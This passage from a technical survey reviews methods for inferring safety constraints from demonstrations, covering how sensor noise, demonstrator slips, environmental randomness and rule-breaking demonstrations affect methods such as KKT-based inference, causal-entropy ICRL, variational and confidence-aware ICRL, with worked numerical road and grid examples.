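Sensor noise is harder to handle than inefficiency, because it can move a recorded point across a boundary that the demonstrator never crossed. Papadimitriou and Li (2023) tested a KKT method under such noise in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*. Their learner looks for constraints with straight boundaries by minimising the squares of the stationarity and slackness residuals, again requiring both inequalities to hold.

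The multipliers and the constraint parameters are both unknown and are multiplied together in the equations, so solving for both at once is hard. The algorithm instead alternates between them, solving for one while holding the other fixed. Each step is a least-squares problem with linear inequalities, which is usually much faster to solve than an integer program. If the number of constraints is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time and stops when another would barely reduce the residual.

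To test the method with noise, Papadimitriou and Li added random errors to the recorded positions of a simulated vehicle that followed a two-dimensional path between two straight boundaries. They averaged the results over ten simulations. From ten noisy demonstrations, the method identified much more of the safe region than the 2020 method of Chou and colleagues, and wrongly included a similar share of the forbidden region. From a single noisy demonstration, it sometimes put a boundary in the wrong place. A second test used a simulated robot arm that did not move exactly as the planning model predicted, so its trajectories were no longer optimal. The method still identified both constraints well, even from one demonstration.

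These errors were small. Even if the reported noise level of 0.005 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.07, on a path several units long. The recorded control inputs were also exact. When every recorded point must be treated as satisfying the constraints, noise of this size moves the boundary only slightly, so the tests don't show what would happen if a demonstrator went well past it.

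### One driver past the line

In the road example, a larger violation gives a smaller multiplier. Suppose the line is at 2 and four drivers all want to stop at 3, but they stop at 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.8. Stationarity gives a driver who stops at x a multiplier of 2(3−x), so the multipliers are 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4.

If every demonstration must be feasible, θ has to be at least 2.8. Moving the line further would only increase the slackness residuals, so the relaxed problem returns θ = 2.8. With this θ, the other three drivers appear inefficient because they stopped up to 0.9 short of the learned line. A car that follows the learned constraint would stop 0.8 past the real line.

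In this example, requiring every demonstration to be feasible puts the estimated line at the furthest stop, as long as nobody reaches 3. More data therefore makes the estimate worse. If stops scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 0.1, the furthest of ten stops is at about 2.15 on average, and the furthest of a thousand is at about 2.32.

To tolerate violations, the learner has to relax feasibility as well. Suppose it drops the requirement and penalises a driver's distance from the line in either direction, weighted by the driver's multiplier:

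2.2|1.9−θ| + 2.0|2.0−θ| + 1.8|2.1−θ| + 0.4|2.8−θ|.

The penalty is smallest at the weighted median, the point where the running total of the weights first reaches half their sum. The weights add up to 6.4, so half is 3.2. The stop at 1.9 contributes 2.2, and the stop at 2.0 brings the running total to 4.2. The estimate is therefore θ = 2.0, where the penalty is 0.72, compared with 4.84 at θ = 2.8. The relaxed problem, which solves for the multipliers and the line together, gives the same answer.

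But this fix overcorrects, because the multipliers are a poor measure of how much a violation should count. A driver who stops at 3 has a multiplier of zero, so they have no effect on the estimate. If 20 drivers stopped at 3 and one stopped at 2, the formula would put the line at 2, even though 20 of the 21 drivers ignored it. Requiring feasibility gets this case right because it moves the line to 3, where it no longer restricts anyone.

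The learner can handle both cases if its objective includes a separate penalty, w Σ max(0, x−θ), which adds w for each unit by which a driver passes the line. The table shows where the learner then puts the line.

| Price w | Stops at 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.8 | Twenty stops at 3 and one at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Feasibility required | 2.8 | 3.0 |

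Any penalty weight between 0.1 and 1 gives a sensible answer for both sets of drivers. Like the cap on the slip rate, the weight limits how much misbehaviour the learner can attribute to slips. The learner cannot estimate the weight by minimising the same objective, since a weight of zero always gives the lowest total.

A fixed penalty per unit of violation also assumes that large errors are rarer than small ones. It penalizes the stop at 2.8 eight times as much as the stop at 2.1. This is reasonable for sensor noise and clumsy braking, but less so for a driver who never saw the line and could stop anywhere beyond it.

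### When noise hides which constraints matter

*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) relaxes feasibility, but it infers the demonstrator's reward and takes the constraints as known. It addresses a flaw in methods that relax only the stationarity condition. These methods keep complementary slackness strict, which forces the multiplier to be zero whenever a recorded point lies off the boundary. With continuous noise, practically every recorded point lies off the boundary, so every multiplier becomes zero. The learner then ignores the constraints and attributes the demonstrator's restraint to a preference.

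Their remedy is to replace the rule g ≤ 0 with an exact penalty, ρ max(0, g), added to the cost. With the line at 2, the driver minimises (x−3)² + ρ max(0, x−2). If ρ is 2 or more, the driver stops at the line, as under a hard constraint. If ρ is 1, the driver goes on to 2.5. In general, the penalty reproduces the hard constraint when ρ is at least as large as the multiplier. The learner estimates ρ along with the weights of the cost function.

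One way to handle noisy data is to replace the sharp corner of the penalty with its average over the noise, so that a constraint can be partly active. If the average recorded point lies exactly on the boundary, the constraint has half its full effect. This falls to 16% if the point lies one standard deviation inside the boundary, and to about 2% at two standard deviations. The size of the noise determines the amount of relaxation, so it doesn't need manual tuning. An alternative that needs less computation, which Rickenbach and colleagues used as a comparison, is to treat any point beyond the boundary as if it were on the boundary. This handles apparent violations but not noise that moves a point inwards.

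They compared the methods on three simulated systems, repeating each experiment ten times with ten demonstrations. On a simple vehicle model with 5% noise, strict slackness gave an average error of 373 in the estimated weights, whose true values were between 3 and 10. Even small amounts of noise can thus ruin a method that relies on the right constraints being active. The less computationally intensive alternative reduced the error to 3.2, and the smoothed penalty reduced it to 0.25. On a mass attached to a spring, that alternative did slightly better than the smoothed penalty (0.39 versus 0.48).

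Adapting this method to unknown constraints would take more than changing which quantities are unknown. The method assumes that the underlying behaviour satisfied the constraints and that the recording errors average out to zero, so it averages the demonstrations. The four stops on the road would give 2.2, because the single large violation pulls the average past the line. The penalty also brings back an ambiguity from the finite-penalty models. A stop at 2.8 is optimal both for a driver who faces a hard line at 2.8 and for one who faces a line at 2 with a penalty of 0.4 for each unit beyond it.

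### Soft feasibility in a neural network

Zhang and colleagues infer constraints using a training objective that penalises violations of feasibility as well as of stationarity and slackness. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, represents the constraint as a neural network whose output is positive for forbidden states and actions. It also learns the dynamics from the demonstrations, so it needs neither a simulator nor known equations of motion. It applies the KKT conditions to one transition at a time because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

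Demonstrations on their own contain little information about what lies beyond the boundary. The learner therefore invents alternatives in four steps.

1. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and add random changes to its actions.
2. Use the learned dynamics to predict where the changed actions would lead.
3. Compare the predicted reward with that of the original actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the stretch ends.
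4. Keep the alternatives that would have earned more, and train the network to give them a positive average output.

This is a new form of the 2018 rule about lower-cost trajectories. Zhang and colleagues prove that every alternative they keep must break the constraint if the demonstrator obeyed it and was globally optimal, and if the learned models are correct. They treat this result as a guide rather than a guarantee because none of these conditions holds exactly in practice.

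On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The main comparison method averaged 0.43, although it also had access to data from policies that might break the rules. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with the comparison method's constraint.

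Because feasibility is only a penalty here, a single bad demonstration could not force the network to allow a region. But all the experts in these tests were supposed to obey the constraints, and the objective would probably still favour a violator. The feasibility penalty lowers the network's output on every demonstrated state. Another term pulls that output towards zero, to stop the network from placing all the demonstrations deep inside the safe region. Together they move the boundary towards any state a violator visited. The invented alternatives might not correct this, because near a violation they only cover behaviour that would have earned more than the violator's. If a driver drives at 43 metres per second where the limit is 40, the learner may classify 45 as forbidden and put the boundary at 43.

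One of their results shows the effect of inefficient demonstrations. In a simpler version of the method, the researchers specified the form of the constraint, a limit on how far back a robot may go, and the learner estimated only the limit's value. This version strictly enforced feasibility and slackness and minimised only the stationarity residual. For one robot, it estimated a limit of −2.98 when the true limit was −3. For a four-legged robot whose demonstrations fitted the KKT conditions less well, it estimated −2.05 when the true limit was again −3. The second estimate therefore ruled out almost a full unit of permitted ground, as one would expect if the learner attributed inefficient behaviour to the constraint.

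### Bounds in place of an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax optimality further by not requiring any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Their method infers rewards, so there is no unknown constraint for a demonstrator to violate. Each demonstrator has a declared bound ε on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within their own bound.

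The method works best when demonstrators have different weaknesses. In one test, 20 portals connected distant parts of a grid, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. The researchers measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose if the learned reward were correct. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20, so the method recovered a good reward even though no demonstrator came close to the best policy. A maximum entropy method, which fits one reward to the combined data, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

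The same idea would carry over to constraints if each demonstrator had two bounds, one on how far they might stop short of the line and one on how far they might pass it. A driver who stops at x, may stop short by u and may overshoot by v implies that

x − v ≤ θ ≤ x + u.

If both bounds are 0.1 for all four drivers on the road, the stop at 2.8 requires θ to be at least 2.7, while the stop at 1.9 requires it to be at most 2.0. No line can satisfy both requirements, so the engineer knows that at least one of the bounds is wrong. Raising the overshoot bound to 0.8 for the driver who stopped at 2.8 leaves only θ = 2.0.

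The engineer could also resolve the conflict by letting the first three drivers stop short by up to 0.9, while keeping every overshoot bound at 0.1. The line would then lie between 2.7 and 2.8, and the engineer would infer three timid drivers instead of one careless one. Kim and colleagues suggest that when the bounds are unknown, engineers should start with loose ones and tighten them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs. For constraints, the result would depend on which bound the engineer tightened first, because tightening the bound on stopping short moves the estimate towards 2.0 and tightening the bound on overshooting moves it towards 2.8.

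## Separating chance in the environment from lack of data

In the road example, every car stopped exactly where its driver chose. In a strong crosswind, a gust can push a car across a forbidden line even if the driver keeps a sensible metre away from it. A learner that uses only the car's path may treat the crossing as proof that the line does not exist. If it also has a model of how the wind behaves, it can instead judge the driver's choice to keep a metre away, which suggests that the line is real.

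### Judging the choice instead of the outcome

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood rests on the maximum entropy principle, which picks the most random distribution over whole trajectories that fits the known facts. In a random environment, some of a trajectory's randomness comes from the surroundings, and the principle counts that too. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, split the total into two parts:

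entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the environment's responses + entropy of the demonstrator's choices.

A model that maximises total entropy therefore predicts that people prefer actions with unpredictable results. Suppose a driver can take a sheltered road, which always leads to the same place, or an exposed road with ten equally likely outcomes, and all the rewards are equal. The model predicts that the driver takes the exposed road 91% of the time. If real drivers take each road half the time, they use the exposed road much less than predicted, and the learner may infer a rule against it.

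Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knows at each moment. In this example it predicts an even split. McPherson and colleagues build their likelihood on it, working backwards from the end of the task:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the permitted actions

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) for a permitted action, and 0 otherwise.

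Q is the reward for an action plus the average value of the states it may lead to. V is the value of a state for someone who usually, but not always, picks the best action. Because Q averages over the possible outcomes, a demonstrator in the model cannot choose to get a lucky one.

### Constraints on risk

McPherson and colleagues write their limit on risk as a chance constraint, which allows an action if, for every forbidden state x,

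P(s′ = x | s,a) ≤ ψ(x),

where ψ(x) is the tolerated risk of entering x. Setting ψ(x) to 0 forbids any risk, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. If a metre's distance from the line carries a 1% risk of crossing it and the tolerated risk is 5%, the driver in the crosswind obeyed the rule even on the trip when the gust came.

The learner also has to estimate the tolerated risk, ψ. Lowering ψ rules out more actions, which raises the likelihood as long as every demonstrated action remains allowed. The best-fitting value is therefore the highest risk of entering x that any demonstrator took. McPherson and colleagues add a lower bound. They find the lowest risk of entering x available in each state from which x is reachable, and ψ can't fall below the largest of these. Without this bound, a demonstrator could reach a state in which every action was forbidden.

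One test of the method used a grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The agent could move in eight directions, and each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven. The first three constraints the algorithm added raised the likelihood sharply. By the fifth, it had recovered the true constraints in the area the demonstrations covered. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of that area, and the algorithm missed some true constraints outside the area.

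McPherson and colleagues did not test how well the method estimates risk tolerance, because they fixed the tolerated risk at 25% for every true and candidate state constraint. On this grid, a move enters a neighbouring cell 90% of the time if aimed at it and 1.4% of the time if aimed elsewhere, so a 25% threshold easily separates the two cases.

The same numbers show how the estimation rule would handle violations. Suppose demonstrators make 1,000 moves from cells next to a forbidden cell X, and 999 of them are aimed elsewhere. About 14 of these will land in X by chance. The rule sets the tolerated risk at 1.4% and keeps the constraint despite these violations. But if the remaining move was aimed at X, even if it missed, the tolerated risk rises to 90%, which allows every action and removes the constraint.

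The method therefore tolerates bad luck, but a single bad choice can distort its estimate. Like the furthest stop on the road, the highest observed risk can never fall as demonstrations are added. A learner could use a high percentile of the observed risks instead of the maximum, but someone would have to decide what share of actions to ignore, which amounts to choosing a cap on the slip rate.

The rule also assumes that demonstrators know the risks they take. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of how people perceive risk might fit human experts better. A driver who mistakes a 10% risk for a 1% risk will look reckless to the learner, even if they tolerate very little risk.

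### Causal entropy in larger problems

McPherson and colleagues' method requires a list of states and known transition probabilities. Baert and colleagues extend causal entropy to continuous problems where the learner has only a simulator. They use the ICRL loop, with a cost function built from learned features of states and actions.

In a grid test, they gradually raised the chance that the environment would ignore the agent's action and move it to a random neighbouring cell. As randomness increased, their method earned slightly less reward and violated constraints slightly more often. Two methods based on ordinary entropy worked at low randomness but failed at higher levels. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues recovered the constraints perfectly without randomness but became unreliable with it, presumably because a trajectory that scores better than a demonstration may only have been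 luckier.

The results depended heavily on the weight of entropy in the training objective. For a simulated swimming robot, the violation rate ranged from 0.2% to 33% across four weights. This weight plays the role of 1/β, so not knowing how reliably people pursue reward is still a problem.

Baert and colleagues note that in the benchmark's highway task, some cars were already breaking the chosen limits when their scenario began, so even an agent trained with the true rules could not avoid every violation.

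Baert and colleagues assume that their own demonstrations contain no violations. However, the cost they learn is finite, so one violation would not erase a constraint. In the two-route example with β = 1, the penalty would settle at 4.94, as before.

### Risk in the total cost

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in a process, such as whether a gust will hit the next car, and more data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For example, if no demonstrator went near a road, we may not know whether it is closed. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) handles both kinds in one version of the ICRL loop.

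For aleatoric uncertainty, they keep a risk measure of the imitation policy's total cost within the budget, rather than the average total cost. The measure is usually the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst x% of trajectories, for a chosen x.

Suppose a driver can pass a cliff in two ways. Staying close to the edge has a cost of 0 on 95% of trips and 10 on the other 5%, so the average cost is 0.5. Keeping well away means driving on a rough verge, which has a cost of 0.6 every time. A limit of 1 on the average cost allows both routes. The same limit on the CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 10% of trips, allows only the verge, where the CVaR is still 0.6. Near the edge the CVaR is 5, because half of the worst trips have a cost of 10 and the other half have a cost of 0.

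Calculating CVaR requires the distribution of future costs, not just its average. Xu and Liu's program learns 64 quantiles of this distribution for each state. It updates them with a version of the usual recursion, which treats the total cost from a state as the immediate cost plus the discounted total cost from the next state, but applies this to distributions rather than averages.

How the policy treats risk can change which constraint the learner infers. Human drivers keep away from a cliff edge partly because of the risk. A policy that considers only average cost may drive on permitted ground right beside the edge, where no demonstrator goes, and the learner would then infer that this ground is forbidden too. A risk-averse policy keeps its distance without needing an extra prohibition. But the engineer has to choose how risk-averse to make it, and if the demonstrators were more cautious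 than the policy, the learner could still mistake their safety margin for a rule.

CVaR adds less when every violation has the same cost. If a trajectory costs 1 with a small probability p and nothing otherwise, its CVaR over the worst 10% is 10p. Limiting this to 0.05 is the same as limiting the average cost to 0.005, so the risk measure just tightens the budget. Xu and Liu used a budget of 10⁻⁸ in their experiments, which makes the two kinds of limit nearly the same. The benefit probably comes from training, where the algorithm also uses the risk measure to evaluate individual actions and so penalises dangerous ones more.

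### Measuring what the learner does not know

For epistemic uncertainty, Xu and Liu measure disagreement between different versions of the constraint network. They create the versions with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The measure is the mutual information between the network's parameters and the label of an unfamiliar trajectory:

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

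Suppose every version gives a trajectory a 50% chance of being allowed. Both terms are 0.69, so the measure is zero. If half the versions instead give it a 99% chance and half give it 1%, the average prediction is still 50% and the first term stays at 0.69. But each version's prediction is nearly certain, so the second term falls to 0.06 and the measure rises to 0.64. Learning the true label here would show which versions were wrong.

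Xu and Liu reduce this quantity by changing the training objective to discourage each version from being overconfident about unfamiliar trajectories, and by adding generated trajectories to the data. The generator is a flow network, which resembles a system of pipes. The flow into each state must equal the flow out of it, and the flow drains where recorded trajectories ended. The generator builds a trajectory by choosing each action with a probability that depends on the flow through it.

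One method trains a generator on the demonstrations and another on the imitation policy's trajectories, then labels the first generator's output as allowed and the second's as forbidden. In grid experiments, this removed some needless prohibitions from places that the few demonstrations did not cover.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the demonstrations. If one recorded trip cuts through X, the generator may produce variations that also cut through X, and the program will label them all as allowed. The versions of the network would then agree more closely, even though the variations add no evidence about whether the driver entered X by mistake.

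### What the experiments found

Xu and Liu compared their method with an adversarial method that puts learned penalties into the reward, a binary classifier, the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, and variational ICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark.

The first tests used three 7-by-7 grids in which the environment replaced 1% of the agent's actions with random ones. The new method violated the constraints on 13%, 9% and 34% of trips, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the lowest rate among the other methods on each grid. The new method also earned the most feasible reward on two of the grids, and the classifier earned slightly more on the third.

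Most of the remaining violations on the third grid can't have come from random actions. When Xu and Liu reduced the share of random actions to 0.1%, the violation rate there was still 38%, but even a 20-step trip would have only about a 2% chance of including at least one random action. Most of the violations must have come from the learned constraint or the policy.

They then added noise to the movements of five simulated robots. Each robot learned from 10 or 50 demonstrations, and the table shows averages over four runs.

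| Robot | Violation rate, Xu and Liu | Lowest rate among the others | Feasible reward, Xu and Liu | Highest reward among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 7% | 29% | 1,714 | 615 |
| Ant | 42% | 29% | 1,314 | 965 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 400 | 222 |
| Swimmer | 86% | 88% | 177 | 106 |
| Pendulum | 52% | 87% | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The method earned the most reward on every robot, but its violation rate was clearly lower on only two, the half-cheetah and the pendulum. For these two, Xu and Liu set the risk level to 0.25, which by their definition averages the worst 25% of outcomes. For the other three they set it to 0.95, which averages the worst 95%. That average can exceed the ordinary one by only about 5%, so the policies for those three robots were hardly risk-averse. This is consistent with risk aversion having reduced the violations, although the robots also differ in other ways.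 Xu and Liu attribute the swimmer's poor results partly to its mechanics, which push it towards the forbidden region.

The method still beat the four other methods in most environments when either the risk measure or the generated trajectories were removed. The generated trajectories helped more on the half-cheetah, ant and walker than on the swimmer and pendulum, which have fewer state dimensions. Xu and Liu explain that a dataset of the same size covers more of a smaller state space, leaving fewer gaps to fill.

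They also gave agents the true constraints, leaving nothing to infer. The policy based on the worst quarter of outcomes usually committed fewer violations than one based on the average, but it was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward. On one grid, it moved diagonally away from a forbidden area, while a standard method went straight along the edge.

In the highway task, Xu and Liu added noise to the car's controls. Their method earned the highest reward with a fairly low violation rate. With the adversarial method, the car broke the speed limit least often but drove too cautiously to be useful.

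More noise did not always make the results worse. Xu and Liu suggest that the program detects a large risk more easily than a small one. Liu and colleagues also found in their benchmark that moderate noise could make the inferred constraints stricter and so reduce violations. A low violation rate in a noisy environment is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right rule.

### A distribution over feasibility

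Variational ICRL deals only with lack of data. Earlier versions of the loop give each state and action a single feasibility score φ. Liu and colleagues instead give each one a Beta distribution over scores between 0 and 1. A neural network outputs each distribution's two parameters, which determine the average score and the spread.

For example, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have an average of 0.5. Their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08, so the second describes a learner that is much surer that the score is near 0.5. BICRL's sampling is impractical in large continuous spaces, so the variational method finds an approximate posterior by maximising

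average log-likelihood of the demonstrations − KL divergence from the prior.

The likelihood is the same one Anwar and colleagues used. The KL term keeps the distributions close to the prior and now serves to prevent needless prohibitions. During training, the policy must satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, which makes it more cautious where the spread is wide.

With clean demonstrations and no added noise, the method never violated the constraint on the half-cheetah, while the single-score method violated it in 40% of runs. On the pendulum, the method's violation rate was 39%, against 73% for the single-score method. It did slightly worse on the ant, with 2% against 0%. When Liu and colleagues added violations to the demonstrations, the single-score method was more robust.

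The spread can be narrow even where data are missing. Liu and colleagues calculate the KL term only at states and actions in the training data, so elsewhere the spread depends on how the network extrapolates. Where there are data, a narrow spread means little uncertainty about the score, but the score is calculated by treating every demonstrated action as evidence that the action is permitted. If demonstrators regularly enter X by mistake, a narrow distribution around a high score for X would indicate high confidence in a wrong score.

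### Asking for a level of confidence

An engineer cannot tell from an average score how likely the learned constraint is to be too loose. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It also uses Beta distributions, but scores a trajectory by a low quantile instead of the average. At 90% confidence, it uses the 10% quantile, the value the true score has a 90% chance of exceeding.

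A neural network compares each new trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison yields two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as partial votes for "feasible" and "infeasible", and the totals determine the Beta distribution. If each parameter equals 1 plus its total votes, as the paper's interpretation suggests, then 20 demonstrations can produce at most Beta(21, 1) for a trajectory with no infeasible votes, whose 10% quantile is 0.90. With 200 demonstrations, this quantile can reach 0.99.

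Because of this ceiling, the method becomes less strict as demonstrations accumulate. If the policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations and try again, or accept a lower level of confidence.

The confidence level has a weaker connection to the truth than its name suggests. The quantile replaces φ in the likelihood, so training adjusts the quantile to fit the demonstrations. In the two-route example, a sufficiently flexible network that follows the likelihood would give X the same score of about 0.007 whether the user asked for 70% or 90%. The choice of confidence level did affect the paper's experiments, so its effect presumably comes from limits on the network, such as the ceiling, and from the details of training.

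The experiments used the same five robots with more noise, as well as the two highway tasks, and repeated each test 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum. At 80% confidence, the walker's violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations brought more reward. In tests with 150 demonstrations and confidence levels from 30% to 90%, higher confidence meant fewer violations but less reward. The researchers found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance.

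These results show that the setting gives useful control over caution, but not that the learned constraint is strict enough as often as promised. The violation rate is the share of trips that break the rule, while the confidence level concerns whether the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. If the learned constraint always failed to forbid some prohibited behavior, but the policy did it on only a quarter of trips, the violation rate would stay below 30% even though the constraint was never strict enough. A direct test would count how many of the 50 learned constraints forbid everything the true one does.

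A separate test compared the network's predicted probabilities with the true labels of 500 trajectories, half of them feasible. The confidence-aware method was better calibrated than variational ICRL on four robots and about equal on the pendulum.

Violating demonstrations would undermine the promise, because the program admitted only trajectories that obeyed the true constraint, and the network treats every demonstration as feasible. A trip through X would count as evidence for allowing similar trips. If 1% of drivers slip into X, collecting more demonstrations adds more of this evidence, while the rising ceiling makes the method less cautious overall. The paper lists its assumption of infallible experts as a limitation.

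### Slips fit neither category

In their survey, Liu and colleagues use "aleatoric" mainly for random transitions in the environment and "epistemic" for states and actions that the data don't cover. Xu and Liu also include randomness in the starting state and the imitation policy. None of these categories covers a demonstrator's mistakes.

An agent's slips and chance in the environment can produce the same movements but leave different logs. Slips look aleatoric because more data won't reveal who will slip next. In Xu and Liu's grid, an environment that replaces 1% of actions with random ones moves the agent in the same way as an agent that picks a random action 1% of the time. If the environment interferes, the log contains the action the agent intended, so the outcome can be excused under McPherson and colleagues' rule. If the agent slips, the log contains the mistaken action, which counts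 under the rule as evidence of what is allowed.

Software agents can record their intended actions, but people usually can't. A driving log, for example, shows how far the driver pressed the pedal but not how far they meant to, so almost every human slip looks like a choice in the data.

The learner could allow for this by adding a slip rate q to the causal entropy model. With eight directions, the probability of a recorded action would become

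(1 − q) P(a|s) + q/8.

In the earlier example, one of the 1,000 moves beside X was aimed at X. If people would choose all eight directions equally often without a ban, then with q = 1% a ban makes that move 100 times less likely and each of the other 999 about 1.14 times as likely. The combined increase for the 999 moves easily outweighs the decrease for the one, so the learner would keep the ban and leave the tolerated risk at 1.4%. None of the methods in this section includes such a term.

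Uncertainty about whether violations are slips is not purely epistemic either, because more trips on the same road would not resolve it. A ban with a high enough slip rate predicts the same crossings as no ban. To tell the two apart, the learner needs different information, such as trips with a different gain or a limit on the slip rate.

Xu and Liu's measure of disagreement would not detect this problem. With enough trips, every version of the network would give X nearly the same score, because they all assume that demonstrators do only what is allowed. The measure would therefore be close to zero.

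### When the model of the environment is wrong

All the methods that attribute some violations to bad luck depend on an accurate model of chance in the environment. If the learner's model estimates that a manoeuvre had a 90% risk of crossing the line when the real risk was 10%, McPherson and colleagues' rule will raise the tolerated risk to 90%, so a careful driver's demonstration will effectively remove the constraint.

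*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) addresses the related problem of a policy that will operate in a different environment from the one where the learner trains. A constraint learned for dry roads, for example, may leave too little room for braking on ice. The method trains the policy against an opponent that represents errors in the assumed dynamics, then adjusts the constraint until the resulting behaviour matches the demonstrations.

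This kind of robustness protects the policy from unexpected conditions after training, but it still relies on the demonstrators having obeyed the rule. Preparing the policy for ice won't reveal that a driver carelessly crossed the line on a dry road.

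## What happens when violations are put into the data

Researchers have rarely tested constraint inference on demonstrations that break the constraint. The main experiment comes from a benchmark that Liu and colleagues posted in 2022 and presented at ICLR in 2023. Their program normally keeps only the trajectories of a trained expert agent that obey the known rule, but for this experiment they left the violating ones in.

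### The benchmark experiment

The experiment used five simulated robots that each had to stay on one side of a line. The half-cheetah, for example, was not allowed to go back past −3, although running backwards is easier for it. Liu and colleagues added random actions to the experts' behaviour to create datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one violating step.

The experiments compared four methods. The adversarial method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the imitation policy's behaviour, and adds the logarithm of the classifier's score to the reward. The binary classifier method uses a similar score as a constraint instead. The other two are the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues and variational ICRL. The table shows how each method did on the half-cheetah with clean data, and how violations affected it.

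| Method | Violation rate, clean data | Feasible reward, clean data | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0% | 3,478 | Among the two most fragile |
| Binary classifier | 47% | 870 | Among the two most fragile |
| Maximum entropy | 40% | 3,025 | Most robust, but much worse at 80% |
| Variational ICRL | 0% | 3,806 | In between |

The last column describes the results in words because Liu and colleagues plotted them as training curves and gave no final values. In general, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell as the share of violating trajectories grew. Liu and colleagues concluded that designing an algorithm robust to violations remains a challenge. One direction they suggested is to assume that experts follow a constraint only with a certain probability, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had done for rules about whole trajectories.

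"Most robust" is relative here, because the maximum entropy method already had high violation rates with perfect demonstrations. On the swimmer the rate was 88%, so bad demonstrations could not raise it much.

### Why one violation hurts some methods more

The two-route example suggests why the adversarial method is so fragile. Let v be the share of demonstrations that cross X and p the share of the policy's trips that do. A perfect classifier gives X a score of v/(v + p). If no demonstration crosses X, the score is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the policy never crosses X.

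Even a single violation in the data limits the penalty. With v at 5%, the score for X cannot fall below 0.05/1.05 even if the policy crosses X every time, so the penalty can never exceed about 3. The penalty also shrinks as the policy learns to avoid X. It settles near 2, which only cancels the reward gained from the shortcut, and the policy crosses X on half its trips.

The maximum entropy method has no such ceiling and keeps lowering φ until the policy crosses X exactly as often as the demonstrators do. The table compares the two methods in the two-route example with β = 1, assuming a perfect classifier and a policy that follows the Boltzmann rule.

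| Demonstrations that cross X | Policy's crossings, maximum entropy | Policy's crossings, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 29% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |

The score φ for X would be 0.03, 0.14 and 0.54 at the benchmark's violation levels of 20%, 50% and 80%. An engineer who forbids anything that scores below 0.5 would therefore keep the ban on X at the first two levels and lose it at 80%. Controlling the benchmark's robots is far more complicated than choosing between two roads, but the maximum entropy method also kept working on them until the 80% level.

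### A simpler method on the same data

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth reran the half-cheetah part of this experiment with the benchmark's own datasets to find out whether ICRL needs its constrained training step.

ICRL usually solves three nested problems: finding a cost function, a weight on that cost that keeps the policy within its budget, and the best policy given both. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the weight is redundant if the learner can scale the cost function by any positive number, because the cost can then absorb the weight. The learner can therefore subtract a learned cost from the reward, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Their full version, IRL-Plus, adds measures to stabilise training, including a penalty on the squared cost along the demonstrators' trajectories.

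The adversarial method earned no feasible reward at any of the three violation levels. IRL-Plus and the maximum entropy method both kept their violation rates near zero at all three. IRL-Plus generally earned more reward, but the difference was statistically significant only at the 20% violation level.

The 2022 experiment had suggested that a constrained training step protects against bad demonstrations. But IRL-Plus has no such step and performed about as well, so the adversarial method's failure probably came from the form of its penalty. Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that their approach is always better, since they also used a different algorithm to train the policy. They tested bad demonstrations on only one robot.

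Hugessen and colleagues' results for the maximum entropy method are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues found that the method deteriorated badly when 80% of the trajectories were violating, and that it broke the rule in 40% of runs even with clean data. The rerun used the same code and settings, yet its violation rate was near zero with 80% of the trajectories violating. The way the two teams summarised their runs may partly explain the difference. Hugessen and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If one training run in five failed completely, it would add 20 percentage points to an ordinary average but would not show up in the interquartile mean.

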